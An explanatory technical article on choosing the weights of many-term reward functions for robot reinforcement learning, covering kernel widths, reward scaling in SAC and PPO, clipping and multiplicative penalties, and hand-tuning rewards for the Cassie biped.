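# Setting the weights of many-term robot rewards: hand-tuning, curricula and automated search

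## What a robot reward with many terms is, and what its weights do

Reinforcement learning trains a robot's controller by trial and error. A program lets the controller act, scores the result at each time step, and changes the controller to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score is called the reward. For a walking robot, it usually combines several measurements. The robot gains reward for moving at the commanded speed and loses it for motor torque, jerky commands or legs striking each other. Each measurement has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. Engineers have to choose the weights because neither the robot's physics nor the learning method determines them.

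Training produces a controller called the policy, typically a neural network that maps what the robot senses, such as joint angles and body velocity, to what its joints do next. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy, in simulation or on the robot. The return is the sum of the rewards along a rollout, usually discounted so that a reward *j* time steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*j*, where γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its value. For a robot that picks 50 actions a second, 100 time steps last two seconds, so this objective is fairly short-sighted. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, treats γ as part of what the designer asks for, just as the reward is.

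Most of this training happens in simulation, because even simple tasks can take millions of steps, robots fall constantly early in training, and a graphics processor can simulate many robots in parallel. Designers then copy the finished policy to the physical robot, which is called sim-to-real transfer.

Three learning algorithms recur in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimization) collects fresh rollouts with the current policy, learns from them for a few passes and discards them. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) stores past experience and reuses it, and trains a policy that always gives the same command in the same situation. SAC (soft actor-critic) also reuses stored experience, but trains a policy that picks its actions partly at random, and adds a bonus for that randomness. Lee recommends PPO as a default where simulation makes fresh rollouts easy to collect,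 and reusing stored data where each step on a robot is hard to collect.

### The weighted sum

The reward at each time step is nearly always a sum of this form:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each rᵢ is a reward term, one measured quantity such as speed error or squared torque. Each wᵢ is the weight on rᵢ, also called a coefficient or a scale. A term with a negative weight is a penalty. Some papers put the minus sign inside the term and print a positive weight, so readers have to check which convention a table uses.

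*System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026), which describes a bicycle robot that drives, balances and jumps, sorts its reward terms into three groups. Task rewards measure how well the robot does its job, for example whether its velocity points toward the target. Style rewards favour a certain body configuration. Regularization rewards penalize torque, joint speed, contact force and abrupt changes of command. Task terms often pass the error through an exponential, which keeps them between 0 and 1, while many penalties are squared values with no upper limit.

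The reward in *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains walking policies for robots of many shapes, has 23 terms: two for tracking the commanded velocity, two for staying alive and 19 penalties. The printed weights range from 0.0004 for joint torque to 30 for base height, a ratio of 75,000. This ratio doesn't measure the terms' relative importance, because the terms are in different units. Suppose heights are in metres and torques in newton-metres. A body 10 centimetres too low has a squared error of 0.01, which gives a penalty of 0.3 after weighting. Joints that each exert 20 newton-metres have a mean squared torque of 400, which gives a similar penalty of 0.16. Most of the difference between the weights is then a conversion of units.

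A weight is best read as an exchange rate between reward terms. If tracking has weight 1 and effort is penalised with weight 0.002, training favours using 100 more units of effort only if that raises the tracking term by more than 0.2. How much a weight affects behaviour depends on how large its term gets and on what the robot would have to give up to make that term smaller, and a table of weights doesn't show either of these.

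### The reward and the task metric

Designers judge a finished policy by a task metric, such as the share of attempts in which the robot reaches the goal, rather than by its reward. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) give the usual reason for not training directly on such a metric, which is that a measure like success rate is too sparse to learn from. If a robot is learning to open a door and never succeeds, every attempt scores zero, and the scores don't show which attempt came closest. A many-term reward gives credit for partial progress, so the policy can improve before its first success.

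So there are two scores, and the designer chooses the reward to do well on the other. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formalizes this for a given learning agent, a set of environments and a fitness function that grades the agent's whole history. The optimal reward is the reward function that produces the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it.

Singh and colleagues' main example is a simulated creature, not a robot, on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps the creature from hunger for a single step, and a thirsty creature cannot eat. Fitness is the number of steps without hunger, so drinking does not add to it directly. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each a choice of four numbers for the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of them produced fitter creatures than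 any reward that depended on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, so it added a penalty of 0.04 for thirst even though thirst is not part of the fitness measure. Only a narrow range of thirst penalties, with the best at 0.04, did better than leaving thirst out. A thirst term with the wrong weight could do worse than no term, and some rewards made drinking so attractive that the creatures did not eat often enough.

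Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that the best reward for an agent can differ from the designer's objective because the agent is limited. For example, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead cannot account for food beyond that distance, and a modified reward can partly compensate. Their formulation is close to robot practice. The designer's objective stays fixed, the agent's reward is a weighted sum of features, and the problem is to find the weights that lead the agent to score highest on the designer's objective.

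Li and colleagues write the same problem for present-day training as

R* = arg max F(A(R))

In the reward design problem, R is a candidate reward, A is the learning algorithm, A(R) is the policy that A produces when it trains on R, and F is the task metric. Because A(R) depends on both the algorithm and the simulator in which it trains, changing either one may change which set of weights is best.

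A search over weights is limited by the metric that ranks its results, and that metric can also be a poor measure of how well a robot moves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined 67 policies that had learned to walk or crawl under automatically designed rewards on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine of them scored above 75% on the benchmark's own metric, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters are a small sample, but a hand-written script that hopped while facing backwards, which is clearly not walking, scored about as well.

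### Why every trial is expensive

The function F(A(R)) has no formula, so finding out how well a policy will do under a given list of weights requires training the policy and measuring its performance. Li and colleagues estimate that, for robot control, one such evaluation takes hours and a full search takes hundreds of hours.

An exhaustive search over the weights quickly becomes impractical. Ten weights with three candidate values each make 59,049 combinations, which would take one machine more than 13 years at two hours per training run. The reward in *Shape Your Body* has 23 terms. A careful comparison also repeats each setting several times, because chance in training means the same weights can give a good policy on one run and a bad one on the next.

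In practice, people propose a reward, train a policy, look at what it does, revise the reward and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that this loop is jokingly called "graduate student descent".

### Standing still and learning to walk

A small invented example shows what can go wrong with a single weight. A robot earns a tracking score between 0 and 1 for matching a commanded walking speed, and pays for effort:

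r = tracking − w × effort

Standing still scores 0 on tracking with an effort of 0, so its reward is 0 for any w. Good walking scores 0.9 on tracking with an effort of 200. An untrained policy's clumsy steps score 0.3 with an effort of 400, because it wastes most of its motion.

Good walking beats standing when 0.9 − 200w is above 0, which requires w below 0.0045. Clumsy steps beat standing only when 0.3 − 400w is above 0, which requires w below 0.00075. For w between these two values, walking well earns more reward than standing, but the clumsy steps that lead to it earn less. At w = 0.002, for example, good walking earns 0.5 per step, standing earns 0, and clumsy steps earn −0.5. A learning algorithm tries variations on what the policy already does. If the robot starts out standing, nearly all the variations it can reach are clumsy steps. Each of them lowers the return, so the updates push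 the policy back toward standing.

The weight can also be too small. For example, a wasteful gait might score 0.95 on tracking, slightly better than good walking, with an effort of 300. It earns more reward than good walking whenever w is below 0.0005. The table gives the reward per step for all four behaviours.

| Behaviour | w = 0.0003 | w = 0.0006 | w = 0.002 | w = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
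| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clumsy steps | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.50 | −2.10 |
| Good walking | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Wasteful walking | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.35 | −0.85 |

At a weight of 0.0003, training leads to the wasteful gait. At 0.006, standing scores highest of the four behaviours, so even a perfect learner would stand. At 0.002, good walking scores highest, but the learner probably never finds it. Only weights between 0.0005 and 0.00075 make good walking the highest-scoring behaviour and also reward the intermediate steps toward it. A designer who sees a motionless robot cannot tell from that alone whether the weight has made standing score higher than walking or has only kept the learner from discovering how to walk.

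*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) describes a typical trap in which the robot saves energy by staying still. The paper splits the reward into a task part and a behaviour part, mixed as (1 − w) × task + w × behaviour. In its four simulated manipulation tasks, the behaviour part covered jerk, effort and smoothness. At w = 0.25, the learning algorithms SAC and TD3 succeeded on average in 62.1% of attempts. Success rose to 97.6% with a simple penalty curriculum, in which the same algorithms learned the task part alone before the penalties were added.

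The policies that began with the task also did better on the full reward, penalties included, averaging 0.349 against 0.282 for those trained on it from the start. This indicates that their advantage did not come simply from moving less smoothly. Direct training had settled on behaviour that earned less of the reward it was optimising, as the robot in the example does at w = 0.002. The result comes from simulation with three random seeds per setting, and the two-stage method also became less successful at higher values of w.

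Rewards for good posture, like penalties, can make a robot stay where it is. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) describes this risk for a robot with wheels and propellers that has to get over steps. The robot earns 0.5 per step for staying within 60 degrees of upright, even when parked. The designers therefore added to the reward for reaching the goal an amount that depends on the time remaining. They matched its rate to what the robot earns per step without making progress, so that the robot loses little or no reward by finishing early.

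### Multiplying every weight by the same number

Doubling every weight in the sum doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Only the ratios between weights determine which policy is best, so a reward with *n* terms has *n* − 1 ratios to set and one overall scale left over.

The scale can still change what the algorithm learns. The clearest case is SAC, which does not maximize the reward alone. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, define its objective as the sum over time of

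r + αH

where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are, and α is a constant called the temperature. Multiply all the weights by *k* and this becomes *k*r + αH, which equals *k* times (r + (α/*k*)H). Making the reward ten times larger has the same effect on the best policy as making the bonus for randomness ten times smaller.

Haarnoja and colleagues varied the scale of the reward on a simulated walker called Ant. With small rewards, the policy stayed close to uniformly random and failed to exploit what it had found. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became almost deterministic, stopped exploring and ended in a poor local optimum. The right scale differed from task to task, and in practice it was the only setting of the algorithm they had to tune.

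Reward scale affects PPO differently. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and updates the policy according to how much better or worse each action turned out than predicted. Lee lists normalizing these differences as an optional step. If they are normalized, the effect of multiplying all the weights by *k* cancels out of the policy's update, though the critic still has to fit returns that are *k* times as large. If they aren't, larger rewards also produce larger policy gradients and make any entropy bonus relatively smaller.

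Later versions of SAC remove much of this sensitivity by adjusting the temperature during training to hold the policy's randomness near a target. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), on an underwater vehicle, states that the reward scale then needs no tuning. Setting a minimum temperature can bring part of the problem back. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), on a robot that follows underwater pipelines, uses the automatic adjustment but stops the temperature from falling below 0.018, so that some randomness always remains. While the temperature is at that minimum, α is fixed again, so halving every weight doubles the bonus for acting at random relative to the reward.

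## How the form of a term changes what its weight does

A weight multiplies the value of its term, so its effect depends on the term's formula. The same weight can shape the robot's behaviour when errors are small but have almost no influence when they are large.

### One time step of a quadruped's reward

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, use one reward for three small four-legged robots, the Unitree A1, Go1 and Go2. It is a plain weighted sum of eight terms. Two of them reward the robot for matching its commanded horizontal and turning speeds, and have the form

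w exp(−e²/σ²)

Here e is the difference between the commanded and actual speed, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the term falls as the error grows. Both terms have σ = 0.5. Five more terms are squared penalties, and the last rewards the robot for the time its feet spend in the air.

Suppose the robot walks 0.25 m/s too slowly while each of its 12 joints exerts 10 newton-metres. The speed term is 1.5 × exp(−0.25) = 1.17, and the torque penalty is 0.0002 × 12 × 10² = 0.24. The table's values for the other six terms are invented but plausible.

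| Term | Weight | State of the robot | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal speed | 1.5 | error of 0.25 m/s | +1.17 |
| Turning speed | 0.75 | error of 0.2 rad/s | +0.64 |
| Time with feet in the air | 0.01 | 0.2 s | +0.002 |
| Vertical speed | −2.0 | 0.1 m/s | −0.02 |
| Roll and pitch speed | −0.05 | 0.5 rad/s each | −0.025 |
| Joint torque | −0.0002 | 10 N·m in each joint | −0.24 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | 100 rad/s² in each joint | −0.03 |
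| Change of command | −0.01 | 0.5 in each joint | −0.03 |
| **Total** | | | **1.46** |

The weight on vertical speed is 10,000 times larger than the weight on torque, yet the vertical speed penalty here is only a twelfth of the torque penalty. Removing the speed error would add 0.33 to the reward, enough to offset raising the torque in every joint from 10 to about 15 newton-metres. At 20 newton-metres the torque penalty reaches 0.96, four times its value at 10, because the term squares the torque.

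### Setting the width and the weight together

Now suppose the same robot stands still when the command is 1.5 m/s. The speed term is 1.5 × exp(−9), or about 0.0002. Speeding up by 0.1 m/s adds only 0.0004 to the reward. Lowering the torque in every joint from 10 to 9.99 newton-metres adds slightly more, so the speed term barely rewards the robot for starting to walk.

Widening the kernel works better than raising the weight, as the table shows for a weight of 1.5. The speed term's slope at an error of 1.5 m/s is about a thousandth of its slope at 0.25 m/s, so a weight large enough to matter at 1.5 m/s would outweigh every penalty once the robot got close to the commanded speed.

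| Speed error | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.49 |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.55 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.03 | 0.55 | 1.17 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The wider kernel reduces precision. For small errors, w exp(−e²/σ²) is close to w − (w/σ²)e², so the term acts like a squared penalty with weight w/σ². Doubling the width σ cuts this effective weight to a quarter, and the designer has to quadruple w to restore it. A published weight is therefore hard to interpret without its width, which some papers leave out.

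*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), which trains a legged robot to cross stepping stones and balance beams, reports that with only the exponential tracking reward, the robot got stuck where the reward was low, stopping in front of obstacles and never crossing them. A common remedy is to reward progress toward a goal position, but this robot could not measure its position, so the designers instead added a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the command.

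Another option is to keep early errors small. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, trained the four-legged Mini Cheetah with a kernel width of 1 m/s and a top command of 3.5 m/s. A robot standing still under that command would earn 0.0005% of the maximum reward. But training began with forward commands of at most about 1 m/s. Under a 1 m/s command, standing still earns 37% of the maximum, and a small increase in speed raises the reward noticeably.

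A designer can also choose the width from the largest error that should still count. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses kernels of the form exp(αe²) for a simulated A1. For speed, α = −18.42, so the term falls to 0.01 at an error of 0.5 m/s. The term for joint speed falls to 0.01 at 12 rad/s, the motor's rated speed, and the term for torque falls to 0.011 at the torque limit of 33.5 newton-metres. The constants appear to follow the rule α = −ln(100)/e², where e is the error at which the term should have nearly vanished.

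A single width may not be enough when errors vary greatly in size. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Go2 with an arm on its back to bring its gripper to targets up to 2.5 metres away. Their position term is exp(−e/σ), and the width σ shrinks in steps, from 0.5 when the gripper is more than 75 centimetres from the target to 0.025 when it is within 5 centimetres. The term therefore has a usable slope both when the robot has to walk towards the target and when it has to correct the last few centimetres.

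Because σ changes in steps, the term can fall as the gripper gets closer. Just outside 10 centimetres, σ is 0.15 and the term is 0.51, but just inside, σ is 0.05 and the term drops to 0.14. It does not exceed 0.51 again until the gripper is within 1.7 centimetres. The trained policy still reached a mean error of 3.2 centimetres. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues acknowledge the jumps and propose a width that varies continuously.

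### Squared, absolute and exponential errors

Squared, absolute and exponential terms differ most in how much they reward the same improvement at different distances from the target. The next table shows the reward for reducing a speed error by 0.1 m/s. With the weights used, the squared and exponential forms agree near zero error, and the squared and absolute forms are equal at an error of 0.5 m/s.

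| Improvement | Squared, −6e² | Absolute, −3\|e\| | Exponential, 1.5 exp(−4e²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0 m/s | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 m/s | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 to 1.4 m/s | 1.74 | 0.30 | 0.0004 |

The absolute form gives the weight a constant meaning. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses it for both forward and turning speed, with a weight of 7. An improvement of 0.1 m/s is worth 0.7 whether the robot is close to its commanded speed or far from it.

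The squared form penalizes small values lightly, which suits quantities such as torque that a robot needs in moderate amounts. But the penalty has no upper limit, and Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) show how this can break training in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*. They used PPO to train simulated robots to reach a target and stay there, with bounded terms for position and a penalty of β times the squared speeds. The robots included the Pendubot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing upright and balance, and a seven-joint Franka arm.

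In one diagnostic run with β = 0, the Pendubot held its target for 6.87 seconds. With β = 1, it held the target for only 0.018 seconds. When Zhang and colleagues kept β = 1 but capped the sum of squared speeds at 4, the time rose to 5.72 seconds. The corresponding times for the arm were 14.58, 0.008 and 9.46 seconds. Averages over five random seeds showed the same drop and recovery.

Their explanation is that PPO's critic learns to predict returns by minimizing squared error, so a few very fast movements with enormous penalties can dominate its training. The Pendubot critic's mean squared error was 26.5 million without the cap and about 1,000 with it. A heavy weight on an uncapped squared term can therefore penalize speed heavily and also spoil learning about all the other terms.

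A small weight on the same speed penalty was sometimes useful. When the arm's reward specified only where the gripper should be, the arm could keep moving its other joints without losing any reward. It stayed within the speed limit in 8.8% of time steps without the penalty and in 77.5% with β = 0.001. When the reward also specified the joint angles, the arm learned to stop without any speed penalty. A weight's effect therefore depends on which motions the other terms already discourage.

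Bounded terms prevent extreme values, which is why Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) chose exponential kernels for every continuous quantity in *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion*. Yu and colleagues do the same, with weights for trotting that sum to 1. Each weight is the largest share of the reward that its term can supply: 0.476 for matching a reference pattern of foot contacts, 0.170 for speed and 0.017 for torque. The largest weight is only 28 times the smallest because the weights don't have to convert units. The drawback is that a bounded penalty barely grows once it is close to saturation, so a policy loses almost no additional reward by driving a joint harder when it is already near its torque limit.

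### Time steps, physical limits and running statistics

Many programs multiply the whole reward by the length of a time step. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues do this, which turns their weights into rates per second. At 50 steps a second, the quadruped's reward of 1.46 from the worked example would become 0.029 per step, or 1.46 for each second of similar walking. Sabatini and colleagues publish their reward sum without this factor. The simulation library mjlab applies the factor to each term separately, as shown in the code reproduced in the *task layer* notes.

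The factor makes it easier to change how often the policy acts. If a designer goes from 50 to 100 steps a second, the reward for a second of steady walking stays the same. Two kinds of term do not carry over so neatly:

- **One-off events.** Sabatini and colleagues give the H1 humanoid a weight of −200 for falling. With the factor, a fall would cost 4 at 50 steps a second but only 2 at 100.
- **Changes between steps.** If the same smooth motion takes twice as many steps, each change of command is half as large and its square is a quarter as large. With the factor, the penalty per second also falls to a quarter.

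The discount factor needs adjusting as well. A γ of 0.99 at 50 steps a second corresponds to about 0.995 at 100.

Dividing a quantity by its physical limit makes its weight easier to interpret. The A1's torque weight of 0.0002 is hard to judge on its own. If each torque is divided by the 33.5 newton-metre limit before squaring, the equivalent weight is 0.22, which is the penalty for running one joint at full torque. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues similarly compare power use with half the nominal peak of the motors, 450 watts for the legs and 20 for the arm. They also average their smoothness term over the joints in each group, so that 12 leg joints don't count twice as much as 6 arm joints by default. If a term is summed instead, its weight may not suit a robot with more joints.

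Some programs divide a term by a statistic that they update during training, such as the largest value so far. The designer then doesn't need to know the limit in advance, but the term's effective weight changes during training. For example, if the largest speed violation so far is 0.2 m/s, a violation of 0.1 m/s counts as a half. After a single violation of 1 m/s, the same 0.1 m/s counts as a tenth, which is an 80% drop even though the designer's weight hasn't changed.

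### Multiplying the task reward by the penalties

In a weighted sum, heavy penalties can make the total negative, and then a robot may do best by ending the attempt early. Ji and colleagues avoid this with a different formula, which Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, adopted for a four-legged robot with adjustable gaits:

r = r_task × exp(−c × penalty)

Here r_task is the sum of the positive terms, penalty is the absolute value of the sum of the weighted negative terms, and c is a constant. The exponential factor lies between 0 and 1, so penalties can shrink the task reward but never make it negative.

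In the previous section, learning pushed the invented robot back to standing still at w = 0.002. With this formula, tracking × exp(−w × effort), and the same weight, standing still earns 0, clumsy steps 0.13, wasteful walking 0.52 and good walking 0.60. Clumsy steps earn more than standing still at every value of w, and good walking earns the most whenever w is above about 0.00054, whereas the weighted sum worked only in a narrow range of w.

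The amount of reward the robot loses for effort now depends on how well it does its task. With Ji and colleagues' torque weight of 0.0006 and c = 0.2, 12 joints each exerting 10 newton-metres reduce the task reward by 13%. That is a loss of 0.67 when the task reward is 5, but 0.07 when it is 0.5. Penalties therefore start small and grow as the policy improves, without any schedule. The protection is weaker if standing still already earns a substantial tracking reward, as it can with a wide kernel, because a motionless robot also incurs few penalties that would shrink that reward.

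Doubling the constant c has the same effect as doubling every penalty weight. Margolis and Agrawal print c = 0.02 and a torque weight of 0.00002. Taken literally, these values reduce the task reward by only 0.05% at the same torques. Either the torque penalty hardly affected their training, or the printed constant and weights follow different scaling conventions, so anyone reusing the weights would need to check the code.

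### Products of task terms

Designers also multiply task terms when the robot has to satisfy all of them. Five terms that each equal 0.8 have an average of 0.8 but a product of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Raising one of them to 1 increases the average by 0.04 and the product by 0.08.

If one of the five terms falls to 0.05 while the others stay at 0.8, the average is still 0.65 but the product is 0.02. Raising one of the good terms from 0.8 to 1 then adds only 0.005 to the product, a sixteenth of what it added before, so there is almost no incentive to improve the good terms. This can be useful if the bad term should come first, but it can stall learning if the robot cannot yet improve that term.

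Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use this effect to make their robot walk to the target before reaching for it. They multiply three terms together: the gripper's position, its orientation and how close the body is to the target. Far from the target, most of the usable reward gradient comes from the body term. Within 30 centimetres, the body term stays at 1, so only the gripper terms can increase the reward further.

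They argue that multiplying position and orientation balances the two without favouring either, but the kernel widths still set the trade-off between them. The product of exp(−a) and exp(−b) is exp(−(a + b)), so the errors, each divided by its width, add up inside the exponential. In the finest bands, 2.5 centimetres of position error lowers the reward as much as 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of rotation error. A weight on the product cannot change that ratio, so a designer who wants more accurate rotation has to narrow the rotation kernel.

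### Clipping the total at zero

A simpler way to avoid negative rewards is to replace the weighted sum with zero whenever it is negative. This option is on by default in *legged robot config*, the settings page of LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework for legged robots.

The reason is again early termination. If a robot that performs poorly receives −0.5 at every step, a long attempt has a discounted return of about −50 at γ = 0.99, while falling over at once may give a return of only −0.5. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this effect on a simulated inverted pendulum. When the reward contained only penalties, ending attempts early created a local optimum in which the pendulum moved straight to the angle that ended the attempt. Adding a bonus for staying alive, or using positive rewards instead of penalties, removed this optimum.

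Clipping removes the advantage of falling early, but it also gives bad behaviours the same score even when some are better than others. At w = 0.002, the invented robot's clumsy steps rise from −0.5 to 0 and tie with standing still, so learning no longer pushes the robot back to standing. But somewhat better steps, with a tracking score of 0.5 and an effort of 300, also score 0, so the robot gets no reward for that improvement. Raising the penalty weight makes more behaviours score 0.

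Clipping also limits how much any penalty can lower the reward in a single step. If Sabatini and colleagues' reward were clipped, the total in the worked example would reach zero at about 27 newton-metres per joint. More torque would not lower the reward for that step any further, and better speed tracking would not raise it until the total before clipping was above zero. Zhang and colleagues capped only the penalty, so the other terms still affect the total.

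### When constraint violations scale down the reward

Some designers move safety limits out of the weighted sum. *CaT* (Chane-Sane et al., 2024) notes that rewards with a dozen terms take a lot of work to tune and still do not guarantee that a robot respects its limits. Its method, Constraints as Terminations, gives each violation a probability δ of ending the stream of future reward and multiplies the current reward by 1 − δ. Larger violations give a larger δ.

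Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues, who use this method for their lunar robot, argue that it conflicts with ordinary penalties. If a step loses 0.6 for power use, a violation with δ = 0.25 reduces that penalty to 0.45. Violent motions tend to use more power and also break torque and speed limits, so the penalty is reduced just when the robot is breaking a limit. They therefore make every term non-negative. For example, they replace the power penalty with a reward of exp(−power/450) for the legs, which is highest when the legs use no power.

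The arithmetic supports a narrower conclusion, that the incentive reverses only when the total is negative. The violation also reduces the task reward, from 1.0 to 0.75, so the total still falls, from 0.4 to 0.3. If the task earned 0.2, the violation would raise the total from −0.4 to −0.3. Clipping or the multiplicative formula would also prevent that. When δ = 1, non-negative terms are multiplied by zero too, so they give no more reason to save power than a penalty would. The lunar experiments varied the constraints, terrain and soil, so they don't measure how much the form of the reward contributed.

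Making every term positive also rewards the robot for doing nothing. With the published weights, a motionless robot receives 1.15 per second for low power and smooth commands, not counting any reward for stability, compared with 5.0 for perfect tracking of the target. Because these rewards are bounded, though, moving reduces them only slightly. Using 100 watts in the legs lowers the power reward by only 0.10 per second.

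## Tuning by hand: bipedal walking on Cassie

Two teams have described revising rewards by hand for Cassie, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics that is about a metre tall and weighs 31 kilograms. In *Learning Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2019), Xie, Dao and colleagues changed what the reward measured after each round. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), Li, Peng and colleagues used the same 12 terms for walking, running and jumping, and adjusted some of their weights.

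### The manual loop

1. Start from the reward terms and weights of a similar robot. For example, Menlo's *Reward Design*, the documentation for a humanoid called Asimov, describes a reward based on open-source ones for other humanoids.
2. Train a policy. Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, report 6 to 25 hours on one graphics processor for humanoid tasks with 9 to 22 reward terms.
3. Watch videos of rollouts and plot each reward term over the course of training.
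4. Name the fault, such as dragging feet, and find the term that ought to discourage it.
5. Change one or two weights, or add a term if none covers the fault. Changing more makes it hard to tell which change had an effect.
6. Train again and compare. NVIDIA's *Training Tips*, from the documentation of a humanoid training framework, recommends testing the final settings with at least five random seeds.

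Sometimes the starting reward table needs few changes. *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) took its reward structure from Legged Gym, a widely copied framework for legged robots, and added one term to make the robot walk more quietly. Training took about three hours.

NVIDIA recommends starting a new reward with the task terms and giving them the highest weights. Designers then add style terms when they see ugly behaviour, and penalties once the robot can learn the task.

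### Reading the curve of each term

Dividing a term's reward curve by its weight makes the curve easier to read. Suppose a speed term with a weight of 1.5 and a kernel width of 0.5 m/s levels off at 0.55. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.37, which corresponds to a steady error of 0.5 m/s. If the commanded speed is also 0.5 m/s, the robot may be standing still.

Changing a weight also rescales the plotted curve of its reward term. Suppose a torque penalty levels off at 0.24 with a weight of 0.0002. The designer doubles the weight, and in the next run the penalty levels off at 0.30. The plot looks worse even though the sum of squared torques has fallen from 1,200 to 750.

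Small penalties can also be misleading when they are summed over a whole attempt, because a robot that falls after one second has little time to collect them. The designer therefore needs to see how long attempts last. NVIDIA treats a drop in their length to almost zero as a sign that the robot has learned to end them early.

Two other comparisons help separate a bad weight from a training problem:

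- If the reward rises while the task metric stays flat, the policy is exploiting the reward and the designer has to change the reward itself.
- If the critic's prediction error stays well above 1, NVIDIA suggests scaling down all the weights together. The threshold is a rule of thumb from one team's setup.

The total reward can level off while the robot's motion is still improving. Morgenstein, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, explained in a 2025 webinar that most of the total comes from large task terms, which the policy learns first. The policy then keeps improving its motion in response to the small penalties, even after the total seems to have converged. Morgenstein therefore trains for two to five times longer than seems necessary. Zhao and colleagues also keep training after the reward levels off. A designer who stops early might raise a smoothness weight when the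 policy only needed more training.

### Replacing the reward after each round

Xie and colleagues began by training Cassie to imitate a reference motion:

r = 0.5 × joint angles + 0.3 × pelvis position + 0.2 × pelvis orientation

Each term is an exponential that equals 1 for a perfect match. With the resulting policy, the physical robot could step in place, but its pelvis shook. An earlier version of the paper, *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (Xie, Clary and colleagues, 2019), explains that the shaking didn't stop the simulated robot from doing its task but caused excessive wear on the real one.

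For the next round they replaced the reward with

r = 0.5 × exp(−|ω|²) + 0.5 × pelvis position

where ω is the angular velocity of the pelvis. They first tried continuing to train the old policy on this reward alone, with a commanded speed of zero. Cassie learned to stand still. A motionless robot in the right place has ω = 0 and earns the maximum reward of 1. Stepping moves the pelvis, so it earns slightly less, and nothing in the new reward asks for steps.

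The obvious remedy is to put the joint-angle term back and look for weights that balance it against the new one. Xie and colleagues instead recorded 3,000 states from rollouts of the old policy, together with the actions it would choose in them. They then trained a new policy to maximize

J = (return on the new reward) − w × (squared difference from the old actions)

with w = 10. The new policy kept stepping, with a much steadier pelvis. They used the same method for other faults, starting from policies trained on different reference motions.

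| What they saw | What the new term rewarded | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvis shaking | Low angular velocity of the pelvis | Steadier stepping and walking |
| Feet hitting the ground hard enough to risk damage | Low vertical speed of both feet | Softer impacts, safe to run |
| Rough movements | Low joint acceleration | Softer, quieter contact |
| Feet rising only 10 cm | Lifting the feet at least 20 cm | Steps up to 20 cm high |

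This avoids a long weighted sum in which each new term disturbs the balance among the old ones. The trade-off now depends mainly on w. If w is too large, the policy can't change enough to fix the fault, but at w = 0 Cassie stood still. Earlier improvements also depend on w, because a later reward may drop the term that produced them.

Xie and colleagues note that this kind of iteration is "often left undocumented". In their appendix, they trace eight final policies back to seven that only imitated reference motions, but don't count the runs they discarded.

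### One table for walking, running and jumping

Li and colleagues trained each skill in three stages. The robot first learned a single command, such as jumping in place. The researchers then varied the commands, and finally the physical properties of the simulated robot and ground. Each reward term has the form exp(−α × error), and the program divides the weights by their sum, so the maximum reward is always 1. Changing the weights between stages therefore doesn't change the overall scale of the reward.

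Li and colleagues' table gives each term a nominal weight, then adjusts it for each skill in stage 1 and in stages 2 and 3 combined. Of the 72 resulting entries, 24 differ from the nominal values: 7 for walking, 5 for running and 12 for jumping. They conclude that tuning was "relatively streamlined", and that the main differences come from whether the robot has to leave the ground. For example, the weight on matching the reference foot height is 3 for walking but 10 for running and jumping. The torque weight is 3 throughout.

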